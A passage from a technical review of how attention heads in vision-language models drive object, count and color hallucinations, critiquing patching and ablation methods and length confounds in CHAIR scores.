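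However, Sandhu and colleagues used only one random set, and a single draw can mislead. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) forced sets of 100 heads in the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one part of the image and measured how far the model's answer followed. Single layer-matched random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, where zero means no influence. When they instead blocked heads from attending to the image, random sets stayed close to zero, so one draw would have been roughly representative. How much random sets vary therefore depends on the intervention, and Sandhu and colleagues did not measure this variation for adapters.

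Kadir and Sonntag rank a chosen set among $R$ random sets with

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of random sets that do at least as well. With one random set, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. A gap of 30 points is wide enough that a second random set would probably not close it, but that is a guess about adapters nobody trained.

The selected adapter's own score is harder to explain. With the adapter alone, 26.5% of captions contained a hallucinated object on the 400 images of the main test, compared with 10.0% on the control images. That difference is too large to be chance. The control images weren't easier either, since the random-head adapter, which did no better than the unmodified model, still produced a hallucinated object in 40.0% of their captions. Some other setting must have differed between the two tests. Caption length is an obvious candidate,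 but the paper doesn't give caption lengths for the control images.

Comparison with random heads is also of limited use, however many sets one draws, because most random heads affect object words very little, while the selected heads were chosen for their large effect on hallucinated words. A better comparison would be 32 heads from the same layers with an equally large effect on grounded words. If training those heads reduced hallucination just as much, the selected heads would be ones that influence object naming in general.

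### Half as many words

The full method adds a second component to the adapter. At each new word, this component averages the image attention of the 32 heads. If the average is below 0.08, the component lowers the logits of object words in proportion to the shortfall. The two components had quite different effects on 400 images.

| Method | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
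| Unmodified model | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Logit penalty only | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

With both, captions shrank by half, and object recall (the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions) fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Sandhu and colleagues explain that human-written COCO captions are short, so an adapter trained to prefer them also learns to write less.

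Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) show in *Less is More* how much shorter captions alone can lower CHAIR. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the ordinary loss, changed only so that it no longer discouraged the model from stopping. CHAIRs fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, average length from 100.6 to 76.2, and recall only from 77.1% to 74.3%. Ordinary training on the same data brought no such improvement. Of the 367 objects that the retrained model left out, 263 were hallucinations. CHAIRi also fell, from 15.4% to 11.3%, even though it is a proportion, because cutting the end of a caption removes the part with the highest proportion of errors.

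A rough calculation shows how much length could matter for the 32 heads. A CHAIRi of 15.6% means about 18.5 hallucinated mentions for every 100 grounded ones, and 9.6% means about 10.6. If grounded mentions fell in line with recall, from 100 to 90, hallucinated mentions fell from 18.5 to about 9.5. That is a drop of roughly half, and the number of words also dropped by roughly half. By this estimate, the model hallucinated about as often per word as before, and what improved was the number of real objects it packed into those words. (Long captions probably repeat objects more often, in which case grounded mentions fell by more than recall and the rate per word did improve somewhat.)

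Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check their method in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* by counting hallucinated mentions per generated token, and report that this rate falls. Counting the same thing for the adapter would replace the guesswork above.

The logit penalty is the cleaner test because it doesn't change output length. Its effect is small, and the fall in CHAIRi could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The penalty and CHAIR also both use a vocabulary derived from COCO. If the penalty pushes the model from "bench" to "wall", which is outside that vocabulary, the CHAIR score will improve even if there is no wall in the picture.

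### The same token limit for every method

Sandhu and colleagues also compared the methods under fixed limits on the number of new tokens.

| Token limit | CHAIRs, unmodified (%) | Words | CHAIRs, full method (%) | Words | Reduction in CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 | 49.5 | 21.5 | 27.9 | 23% |
| 80 | 36.5 | 60.8 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 37% |
| 128 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 21.5 | 43.7 | 58% |

This rules out the explanation that the unmodified model did worse only because it had room for more tokens. Even at a limit of 64 tokens, which cuts off many of its captions, it hallucinates more than the trained model. But the two models' captions still differ in length under a shared limit, because the trained model stops well before reaching it. The reduction grows from 23% to 58% entirely because the unmodified model keeps adding objects as the limit rises.

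The closest match in length is between the full method at 128 tokens, which writes 43.7 words and scores 21.5% on CHAIRs, and the unmodified model at 64 tokens, which writes 49.5 words and scores 28.0%. Between 64 and 80 tokens, each extra word raises the unmodified model's CHAIRs by about 0.75 points. At that rate, the unmodified model would score roughly 24% at 43.7 words, two or three points above the full method. With 400 images, a gap that small could be chance.

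That comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, since its 44 words are often a complete description, while the unmodified model's captions break off before they reach the background. The trained model also seems to do more than stop early. From the lowest limit to the highest, its captions grew by 16 words and its CHAIRs did not rise, while the unmodified model's CHAIRs rose 8.5 points with 11 extra words. So some of the improvement is probably real, but caption length could account for a large share of it.

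This limits what the random-head control can establish. The random-head adapter was trained on the same short human captions and did not reduce CHAIRs, but it may also have failed to shorten the model's captions. If so, the 32 selected heads differ from the random ones in how much they affect when the model stops, and that difference alone could explain the control's result.

### A lower CHAIR score and the cause of the error

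A fall in CHAIR after an intervention on some heads does not by itself show that those heads caused the hallucinations. Yu and colleagues lowered CHAIRs in LLaVA-1.5 from 47.6% to 28.2% without selecting any heads, by correcting the model's internal vectors when they changed abruptly between layers or between words. Recall fell from 80.6% to 72.0%, much as it did with the 32 heads. A strong enough intervention can also lower the score by making the model say very little. When Jiang and colleagues raised the strength of their attention intervention from 0.5 to 0.6, CHAIRs in LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 25.0% to 1.0%, but F1, which also accounts for the real objects mentioned, dropped from 76.1 to 49.3.

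A correction need not work at the source of the error, as with Yang and colleagues' retraining. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers where two text models recall facts with the layers where editing a fact works best. In one model, these layers matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). In the other, edits worked across a much wider range of layers and the correlation was only 0.33, although three ways of locating the recall agreed. Similarly, Kadir and Sonntag found that the set of heads Qwen3-VL-8B relied on most was no better for steering its answers than random sets from the same layers (scores of 0.148 and 0.147).

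A more direct test of the 32 heads would keep the original captions fixed and measure how the adapter changes the log probability of each object word in them, so that caption length could not affect the result. If the log probability of the hallucinated "bench" fell much further than that of the real "phone", with both words at similar points in their captions, the heads would have some specific connection to hallucinated objects. If both fell equally, the adapter would have made the model less likely to name objects in general.

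## Swapping head activations when the question assumes an absent object

In a caption, the hallucinated word and the grounded one appear at different points in the text, which makes them hard to compare. With a question, a researcher can keep the image fixed and change only the wording. Suppose the researcher shows a VLM the photograph of the woman on the phone, which has no bench in it, and asks, "What color is the bench?" If the model answers "The bench is green", it is repeating an object from the question, whereas in a caption it would have introduced the bench without being prompted.

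The May 2026 paper on MACI, a method for reducing this kind of error, searched for the heads responsible in five VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) had already located related "false premise heads" in text-only models, and *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had described related heads that copy a false count from the prompt.

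### The MMMC questions

The MACI team used a benchmark called MMMC (Multimodal Modality Conflict). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, built it from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and human-written questions. For each image, they took a real question and had GPT-4o-mini change part of it. To create an object conflict, GPT-4o-mini had to swap in an object that was not among the image's labels. A photograph of a hummingbird, for example, comes with the question "How many fins does the fish have?" Other questions give a real object a false attribute or a false relationship to another object. People checked the results, which matters because the labels are incomplete. The benchmark has 20,000 questions, 2,000 of them for testing.

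A second language model then judges whether each answer treats the false premise as true. The judge doesn't see the image, but its prompt includes the fact that the premise is false. Judging can still be difficult. The VLM InstructBLIP answered the question about the fish with "0", which could mean that the fish has no fins or that there is no fish. This model's hallucination rate was 82.1% with one judge and 70.6% with another.

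Zhang and colleagues report hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 91.4% on object conflicts, 97.2% on attribute conflicts and 96.5% on relationship conflicts. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 51.0%, 69.5% and 80.3%. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up, so only those from the same set-up are comparable. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated on 69.7% of the test questions in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation and on 41.7% in the MACI team's, although both used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The model version or the prompt may have differed.

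### Scoring a head by the gap between two answers

MACI ran each model twice on the same image, once with the misleading question and once with a neutral one. For the woman on the phone, the neutral question might be "What is the woman doing?" MACI then repeated the misleading run with one head's activation copied from the neutral run.

They measured the model's preference with the hallucination advantage, which is the log probability of the hallucinated answer minus that of the factual one:

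$$\text{HA}=\log P(y_{\text{hallucinated}}\mid v,q)-\log P(y_{\text{factual}}\mid v,q)$$

Here $v$ is the image and $q$ the question. A positive value means that the model prefers "The bench is green" to "There is no bench in the image". The score of a head $h$ is the average drop in this advantage over 256 samples:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\Big[\text{HA}_i-\text{HA}_i^{\,h\leftarrow\text{neutral}}\Big]$$

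The second term is the advantage in the misleading run after the swap. A positive score marks a driving head, and a negative score marks a resisting head. The following invented numbers show the calculation for one sample.

| Misleading run | Log probability, hallucinated | Log probability, factual | HA | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −1.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 | |
| Head A swapped | −1.4 | −2.2 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
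| Head B swapped | −0.8 | −2.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 |
| Head C swapped | −1.5 | −3.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Head D swapped | −1.7 | −2.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Swapping head A moves the model towards the factual answer, so A is a driving head, although the green bench remains the more likely answer. Swapping head B makes the hallucination more likely, so B is a resisting head. Head C supports both answers equally, so it scores zero. Sandhu and colleagues' ablation step, which looked only at hallucinated words, would have counted C as contributing to the hallucination.

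Head D has the same score as head A, but swapping it only makes the hallucinated answer less likely, without making the factual one any more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this type of false positive. When one answer is much more likely than the other, a swap that merely disrupts the model tends to even out the probabilities, which lowers the likelier answer's probability the most. They recommend checking the two answers' log probabilities separately.

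Another safeguard is to swap in activations from two different runs. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers. They replaced each head's output first with its output from an image-only run, then with its output from a text-only run. A head scores above zero on an example only if the first swap pushes the model towards the image's answer and the second pushes it towards the text's. Its score is then the smaller of the two effects. If the swaps only disrupted the model, both would shrink the gap between the answers, so one would push the wrong way and the head would score zero. The MACI team's score doesn't include this check.

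Averaging can also hide a head that increases hallucination on half of the questions and reduces it equally on the other half, because its average effect is near zero. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* instead ranks heads by the number of questions on which their influence exceeds a threshold, which would reveal such a head.

### Path patching and activation patching

The MACI team call their procedure path patching, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced that term for something more specific than swapping a head's activation.

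To see the difference, take a model with an early head $f$ and a later head $g$, and ignore everything else. The final vector is

$$y=x+f(x)+g\big(x+f(x)\big).$$

The early head appears twice because it adds to the final vector directly and also changes what the later head receives. Let $f'$ be the early head's output in the neutral run. Activation patching replaces it in both places:

$$y_{\text{activation}}=x+f'+g(x+f').$$

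Path patching replaces it only along a chosen path. For the direct path to the output, this gives

$$y_{\text{path}}=x+f'+g\big(x+f(x)\big).$$

The later head's behavior does not change. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to any set of paths through a network.

In a real model, Wang and colleagues need four runs. In the first two, they record the activations on the two inputs. In the third, they swap the chosen head's output, freeze all other heads at their original values, let the MLPs respond, and record the value that reaches the receiver. The receiver may be the final vector or the input to another head. The fourth is a normal run with the recorded value inserted at the receiver.

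Wang and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John visit a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Patching the direct path to the output revealed three heads in the last layers that copy "Mary" into the answer. Other heads stop these three from attending to "John". Patching the direct path missed them because they work only by changing what the copying heads attend to, so they were found by patching the paths into the copying heads' queries.

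The MACI team's equation describes activation patching, because it replaces one head's activation and holds no other component fixed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design, swapping one head at a time between two questions about the same image, and does call it activation patching.

A driving head can have a high activation patching score without writing the false answer itself. For example, one head might carry the word "bench" from the question to the position where the answer begins, and another might read it there and promote "green". Activation patching gives both heads a positive score, but path patching to the output would pick out only the second.

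### Many driving heads and a few strong resisting ones

The MACI team found both kinds of head in all five models, with the same imbalance between them. The driving heads have about 1.51 times the total weight (the sum of absolute scores) of the resisting heads. The resisting weight is more concentrated, with 27.2% of it in the top five heads, compared with 14.0% of the driving weight.

If we treat these figures as if they came from a single model and set the total resisting weight to 1, the total driving weight is 1.51. The top five resisting heads hold 0.27 and the top five driving heads hold 0.21, so the top resisting heads are, if anything, stronger. Without the top five on each side, driving still outweighs resisting by 1.30 to 0.73. The driving side leads because it has many weaker heads. The MACI team conclude that the models are biased towards the false premise because broad driving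 influence outweighs localized resistance.

The ratio of 1.51 is weak support for that conclusion, because the design makes a ratio above 1 likely. Copying all heads' activations from the neutral run at once would largely turn the misleading run into the neutral run, where the hallucination advantage is lower if the neutral question works as intended. If the effects of single heads roughly add up, the positive scores have to exceed the negative ones by about the size of that drop. Almost any question that misleads the model would then produce more driving weight than resisting weight. Lietzow and colleagues avoid this by dividing each head's effect by the full difference between the two runs, which gives the share of the difference that the head accounts for.

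The concentration of the resisting weight is more informative, since this argument gives no reason to expect it. But the long list of driving heads may partly reflect the method. If the word "bench" passes through a chain of four heads, swapping any of them breaks the chain, so each one gets credit for the same effect. Mild disruption would also lengthen the list, since swapping almost any head would slightly reduce a leading answer's large advantage. If disruption is the cause, questions where the factual answer starts ahead should instead show many weak resisting heads.

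MACI also split its samples in half and repeated the search on each half. On average, 79.6% of the top 30 driving heads (about 24) and 64.7% of the top 30 resisting heads (about 19) were the same. This overlap is a more useful check than the rank correlation across all heads that Yang and colleagues reported. The lower overlap for resisting heads is consistent with only a handful having a clear effect, because most of the top 30 would then have scores near zero and be selected by chance.

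The role of the resisting heads is less clear. They may detect that the photograph has no bench, or they may lower the score of whichever answer is ahead, true or false. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the score of the correct name, and suggest that these heads help the model avoid a high loss when it is wrong. When they removed the three copying heads, one of the two began to raise the correct name's score instead. A head that lowers the score of any leading answer would look like a resisting head on a misleading question, but it would lower the score of a correct answer just as much on an ordinary one.

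MACI trained simple classifiers to detect a conflict from the heads' activations. On attribute conflicts in Qwen2.5-VL, classifiers using the resisting heads reached an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.849 for the driving heads. (AUROC is the chance that a conflicting question gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, the driving heads did slightly better. Both groups therefore contain information about the conflict, and the resisting heads don't stand out as the place where the model detects it.

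### Switching off the two groups

The scores come from swaps on fixed answers, so MACI also tested the models on 500 held-out questions, letting them answer freely with either the top 30 driving heads or the top 30 resisting heads switched off. Removing the driving heads reduced hallucinations, while removing the resisting heads increased them. This is good evidence that the signs of the scores carry over to free generation, because disruption alone would be unlikely to push the hallucination rate in opposite directions.

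The team identified the heads by swapping activations but tested them with zero ablation. They also tried mean ablation, but it made the generated text unstable. The groups still had the expected effects under a different intervention, which is reassuring, though zero ablation also removes anything the head contributes to ordinary language.

For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, drawn from all layers, and averaged the results over five draws. Like the random heads in Yang and colleagues' retraining test, these weren't matched to the selected heads by layer depth. Kadir and Sonntag's masking test includes a harder comparison, with sets meant to cause general damage, such as whole layers or 400 random heads. Those sets scored at most 0.025 on their measure of necessity, while the selected heads scored 0.125. A similar test here would show whether changing the driving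 heads lowers hallucination more than changing other heads that matter just as much for answering questions.

Lietzow and colleagues' results seem to disagree about the resisting heads. They showed models recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color the strawberry in the image is or what color a strawberry usually is. Removing the heads that promoted the answer from memory changed 68% to 96% of those answers to the color in the image. Removing the opposing heads, which they call suppressing heads, changed only 0.5% to 19.2%. But removing a head that opposes the current answer should strengthen that answer, so counting changed answers can miss the head's effect. They also studied a conflict between the image and the model's memory, rather than between the image and the question.

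### Other conflicts and ordinary questions

The MACI team identified the driving heads on object conflicts. Switching them off lowered the hallucination rate on these conflicts from 44.39% to 22.43% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 28.83% to 22.50% in Qwen2.5-VL. The team then tested the same heads, without a new search, on attribute and relationship conflicts and on a second benchmark with contradictory inputs. Hallucination also fell on the second benchmark, so the heads probably don't respond only to how MMMC phrases its questions.

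MACI itself switches off the driving heads only when a classifier detects a conflict between the question and the image. The table shows, in percent, its effect on the whole MMMC test and on accuracy for ordinary questions.

| Model | Driving heads switched off | Hallucination before | Hallucination after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
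| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 27.5 | 24.0 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| InternVL3 | 47 | 66.8 | 42.3 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 50 | 41.7 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 65.1 |
| LLaVA | 64 | 85.1 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 60.6 |

Hallucination fell most in the three models that hallucinated most, which are also the models in which the team switched off the most heads. Even then, LLaVA's answers still followed the false premise on 63.5% of the questions. Either other components can produce the error on their own, or they compensate for the missing heads. In GPT-2 small, such self-repair was nearly complete. After Wang and colleagues removed its three main copying heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%.

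Switching off the driving heads lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 3.3 points in InternVL3 and 1.5 points in LLaVA, so these heads do more than promote false premises. A simpler explanation that fits the loss is that many of them carry the content of the question into the answer. This helps when the question is about an object in the image, such as the phone, but misleads the model when the object is absent, as the bench is.

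The table probably understates how much the intervention reduces accuracy when it is applied to ordinary questions, because it leaves the heads unchanged whenever the classifier recognises a question as ordinary. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary question in five, InternVL3's loss of 3.3 points would come entirely from that fifth, where accuracy would have dropped by about 16 points. Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy, but the intervention removed only about a tenth of its hallucinations.

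## Removing the heads that copy a false count from the prompt

MACI's driving heads may simply carry the content of the question into the answer. This is easier to test when the prompt contains a number, because it is easy to see whether the answer repeats that number and to check the correct count. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, by Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, uses prompts such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a photograph of three waterlilies.

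### Four waterlilies in a photograph of three

Rudman and colleagues tested three VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The photographs came from CountBench, a set of 491 images for testing how well models count. Each model first had to count the objects in each image, such as waterlilies, and only the images it counted correctly (77% to 80% of them) stayed in the experiment. It then had to describe between one and five more objects than the image showed. A program took the first number in the answer, skipping negated ones such as "there are not eight".

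The models described the extra objects as well as repeating false counts such as "4 waterlilies", which suggests they were doing more than going along with the user's wording. Janus-Pro, for instance, reported four croissants on a cutting board, two side by side and two slightly overlapping. With the heads discussed below removed, it reported two.

When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count, but they copied the false count from the prompt in 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. Above four objects, they copied it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, however far off it was, and some answers described 59 cats in a picture of nine. Rudman and colleagues suggest that models copy more when their own count is less certain. As evidence, they found that the probabilities a model gave to the possible counts when asked the plain question correlated with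 whether it later copied the false count. The correlation was 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and 0.46 in Janus-Pro, but only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision.

### Averaging a head's output over the tokens

To find the heads responsible, they used a form of mean ablation in which the average comes from the same input rather than from many, and runs over its $T$ tokens:

$$\mu_h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_{h,t},\qquad H_{h,t}\rightarrow\mu_h\ \text{ for every } t .$$

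$H_{h,t}$ is the output of head $h$ at token $t$. Suppose a head adds a vector only at the token "4" and nothing elsewhere, in an input of 1,000 tokens. After the ablation, every token gets a thousandth of that vector, so later layers can hardly tell where the number was or what it was. If the head adds the same vector at every token, the ablation changes nothing, even if that vector is specific to this photograph. The method therefore tests whether it matters that the head treats different tokens differently. (It also lets a trace of later words reach earlier positions, which cannot happen in the intact model.)

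A head's score is the share of copied counts that switch to the true count when the head is ablated. This is a stricter test than a change in probability, because the answer itself has to change. But the score leaves out cases where ablating the head changes a wrong "four" to a wrong "five", or to an answer with no number. It also can't identify resisting heads, because it is calculated only from answers that were already wrong.

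After ranking the heads one by one, Rudman and colleagues ablated the highest-ranked ones together. The table shows the percentage of copied counts that switched to the true count.

| Model | Best head | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.99 | 72.35 | 73.68 | 83.08 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.90 | 67.14 | 66.86 | 3.43 |
| Janus-Pro | 31.18 | 65.06 | 73.19 | 77.91 |

A single head in the first layer, L0H3 (layers are numbered from 0), accounts for almost half of the possible corrections in LLaVA-OneVision. This score is not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' contrastive scores, but copying a stated number seems to depend on far fewer heads than inventing an object does.

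Qwen2-VL's score collapses to 3.43% when ten heads are removed. Rudman and colleagues attributed this to interference with the model's ability to generate text, and settled on removing three heads for Qwen2-VL and ten for the other two models. The collapse shows that a low score can be misleading, because 3.43% would normally suggest that the heads are irrelevant to copying, even though the ten include the top three.

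### What the models answer without these heads

Removing the chosen heads almost stopped the models from copying the false count. For comparison, Rudman and colleagues also removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. All figures are percentages of answers to the misleading prompts.

| Model | Copied count: intact | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed | True count: intact | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed |
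|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.58 | 37.80 | 1.42 | 45.68 | 48.50 | 77.80 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.51 | 54.60 | 3.22 | 37.70 | 39.00 | 70.66 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.10 | 58.30 | 10.19 | 30.54 | 34.00 | 70.90 |

The gap between ablating these heads and ablating random ones is so wide that neither the heads' depth nor an unlucky random draw is likely to explain it. Counting accuracy under the plain question rose from 76.89% to 81.24% in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about a point in the other two models, so the ablation did not simply damage them.

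Removing the heads didn't turn every copied count into a correct one. In Qwen2-VL, copying fell by 53 points while true counts rose by 33. Some of the remaining answers contained no number. Others must have contained a number that was neither the true count nor the one in the prompt, because 16% to 26% of the numbers the models gave after the ablation were wrong, and far fewer than that matched the prompt. The models had counted the objects in these images correctly when asked directly, so stopping them from copying the false number doesn't fully restore the count. Describing objects may draw on a model's counting less reliably than answering a "how many" question does.

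The heads' attention shows no clear pattern, so Rudman and colleagues examined how the answers were worded. The prompts always gave the number as a digit. A model asked to describe "the 3 cats" in a picture of two can repeat "3 cats", change only the format ("three cats"), correct only the number ("2 cats"), or change both ("two cats"). Before the ablation, 44% of Janus-Pro's numbers were digits, and nearly all of these were wrong. Afterwards, only 3% were digits. LLaVA-OneVision mostly wrote numbers as words even before the ablation, so for this model the ablation changed the number itself.

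They also measured how the ablation affects the probability of the right number when the prompt contains it. In Janus-Pro, the digit became less likely and the word more likely. In Qwen2-VL the opposite happened, so they conclude that the ablation makes this model copy the format of the prompt more. This conclusion holds for true counts and for the color test below, but not for false counts, where Qwen2-VL's share of digits fell from 28% to 5%. In all three models, removing the heads changes the answers even when nothing in the prompt is false. The heads therefore seem to handle numbers from the prompt in general, and the hallucination is a side effect when the number is wrong.

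### Heads in layer 0, and why two models share them

Seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision are in layer 0, as are five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. In Janus-Pro, three of the ten are in layers 0 and 1. A head in layer 0 receives the vectors that enter the language model, so the vector for "4" contains little more than the token itself, and the image tokens come straight from the connector. The head can't yet have compared the number with the flowers. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the number enters the computation before the model has combined text and image in any depth, and then affects everything the model computes afterward.

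A less specific explanation could also account for this result. Layer 0 may contain heads that link neighboring words, such as "4" and "waterlilies". If averaging such a head's output weakens that link, later layers would process something closer to "Describe the waterlilies", and the model would give its own count because it no longer connected the number to the flowers. The heads would then be needed to process the prompt, while other parts of the model copied the count.

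Rudman and colleagues checked whether the models could still copy text when they should. They asked each model to repeat a sentence, such as "There is a dog in the image", if it was true. Accuracy stayed at 100% in LLaVA-OneVision and 99% in Janus-Pro, and fell from 100% to 96% in Qwen2-VL. This rules out a general failure to copy, but the sentences contained no numbers. A better test would be to ask a question whose correct answer is the number in the prompt, such as how many waterlilies the user mentioned.

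The lists for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five heads: L0H3, L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15. L0H3 and L0H6 are the top two on both lists, in the same order, and all three heads in Qwen2-VL's final set are among LLaVA-OneVision's ten. The models have different vision encoders and feed the image into the language model differently, but both start from the language model Qwen2.

The overlap is good evidence that the heads come from Qwen2, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 6, along with their weights, would leave the sum unchanged. Two networks trained from different starting points would therefore use the same head number for the same function only by chance. Janus-Pro's list also contains an L0H24, but that model is built on DeepSeek-LLM, so the matching number isn't evidence of a shared origin.

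The overlap also isn't just a result of both lists favoring layer 0. Each layer of these models has 28 heads. If we drew five heads at random from one layer for one list and seven from the same layer for the other, the lists would share 1.25 heads on average, and four or more less than 1% of the time.

Copying may have become stronger when each model learned to process images, so the shared heads don't show that Qwen2 already behaved this way. Running the experiment on Qwen2 would settle that. A researcher could describe a photograph of three waterlilies in words, ask for a description of the four waterlilies, and see whether the same heads matter.

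### From false counts to false colors

To test whether the heads handle only numbers, Rudman and colleagues reused the same sets of heads on prompts that name a wrong color. The images came from Visual CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) that shows everyday objects in their normal and altered colors. In one example, the model has to "describe the purple banana" when the banana is yellow.

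LLaVA-OneVision repeated the false color in 99.0% of its answers before the ablation and 4.8% afterwards. The figure fell from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. After the ablation, between 10% and 16% of answers avoided the error by naming no color. The share of answers with the correct color still rose from 1% to 79% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 20% to 70% in Qwen2-VL and from 15% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

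The transfer to colors is the strongest evidence that the heads have a function beyond counting, because the researchers chose them without using colors. It also makes selection bias an unlikely explanation for the drop in copied counts. The weaker transfer in Janus-Pro suggests that some of its ten heads deal mainly with numbers, or that other heads in that model copy colors.

### Would the same heads invent a bench?

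In both tests, the falsehood is already in the prompt. When a model invents a bench in a caption, the earlier text doesn't contain the word "bench", so a head that only copies from the text can't produce the first false mention. It could still help sustain the error, for instance by repeating "bench" later in the caption. A head that more broadly favors text over the image could do both.

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false premise increases hallucination. For each of several thousand photographs, they chose an object that was absent but typical of the scene, such as a chair next to a table. They asked whether the object was there, and also asked a question that assumed it was, such as what color the chair was. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly said the object was absent in 86.8% of cases when asked directly, but rejected the false premise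 in only 59.3%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 54.6% and 6.3%.

So a false premise makes hallucination much worse, but LLaVA-1.5 also accepts almost half of the plausible absent objects without one. The two errors don't always occur together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse than Qwen2-VL-7B on the direct questions (81.5%) but better on the false premises (64.8%). If the same heads caused both errors, we would expect a model that resists one better to resist the other better too. However, the questions also differ in form, and a language model judged the answers to the open ones.

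POPE asks direct yes/no questions, which should help separate copying a false count from inventing objects. Removing the copying heads left POPE accuracy at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and raised it from 85.0% to 86.0% in Qwen2-VL and from 86.3% to 87.3% in Janus-Pro. At first sight, these results suggest that the heads have little to do with objects that a model invents by itself.

But POPE is a poor test of this, since deactivating the heads that Yang and colleagues found in captions didn't change the POPE score either. Which heads favor wrong answers depends heavily on the form of the answer. Qian and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much each one favored wrong answers over right ones. Rankings from two sets of yes/no questions correlated at 0.82 to 0.84. When they turned the questions into multiple choice, with the same images, the correlation with the yes/no ranking was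 only 0.12. An unchanged POPE score therefore shows that a head doesn't affect the choice between "yes" and "no", but it is little evidence about the head's role in captions.

Comparing the published lists of heads doesn't help much, since Yang and colleagues studied a model built on Vicuna, whose head numbers don't correspond to Qwen2's. Layer depth can be compared, and it differs, with their heads in the middle and late layers. But the heads involved in responding to a false premise aren't always in layer 0. The MACI paper, *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports both driving and resisting heads in the middle and deep layers.

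Rudman and colleagues didn't test whether removing the copying heads changes how many objects the model invents in ordinary captions. With the heads removed, the first invented object in each caption should appear less often if the heads favor text broadly, and as often as before if they only copy.

Removing single heads failed in one case to correct answers the image didn't support. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models for the angle of a slanted surface covered in dots. The models kept giving the same few answers, such as 0 or 45 degrees, whatever the picture showed. The researchers ablated each of the 784 heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, the model in which removing L0H3 had corrected 39% of copied counts, and each of the 576 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. No single head was responsible for the fixed answers, and one ablation made a model start copying an example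 value of −23 degrees from the prompt. Falling back on a habitual answer therefore seems to be a different problem from copying an answer from the prompt, or at least to involve more heads.

### When memory contradicts the image

A habitual answer can also come from knowledge, as when a model calls a blue strawberry red. Lietzow and colleagues looked for the heads that cause such answers, using recolored objects from Visual CounterFact. They asked about the strawberry's color either "here" or "usually", and only this wording determined whether the right answer was blue or red.

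The image was hard to ignore. The table's first two columns show accuracy on the "usually" question. The last two show the share of answers that changed when the researchers removed the heads that promote the answer from memory. All figures except the head counts are percentages.

| Model | Normal color | Altered color | Heads removed | Memory answers changed | Image answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
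| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1 | 17.7 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7 | 55.7 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7 | 21.7 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
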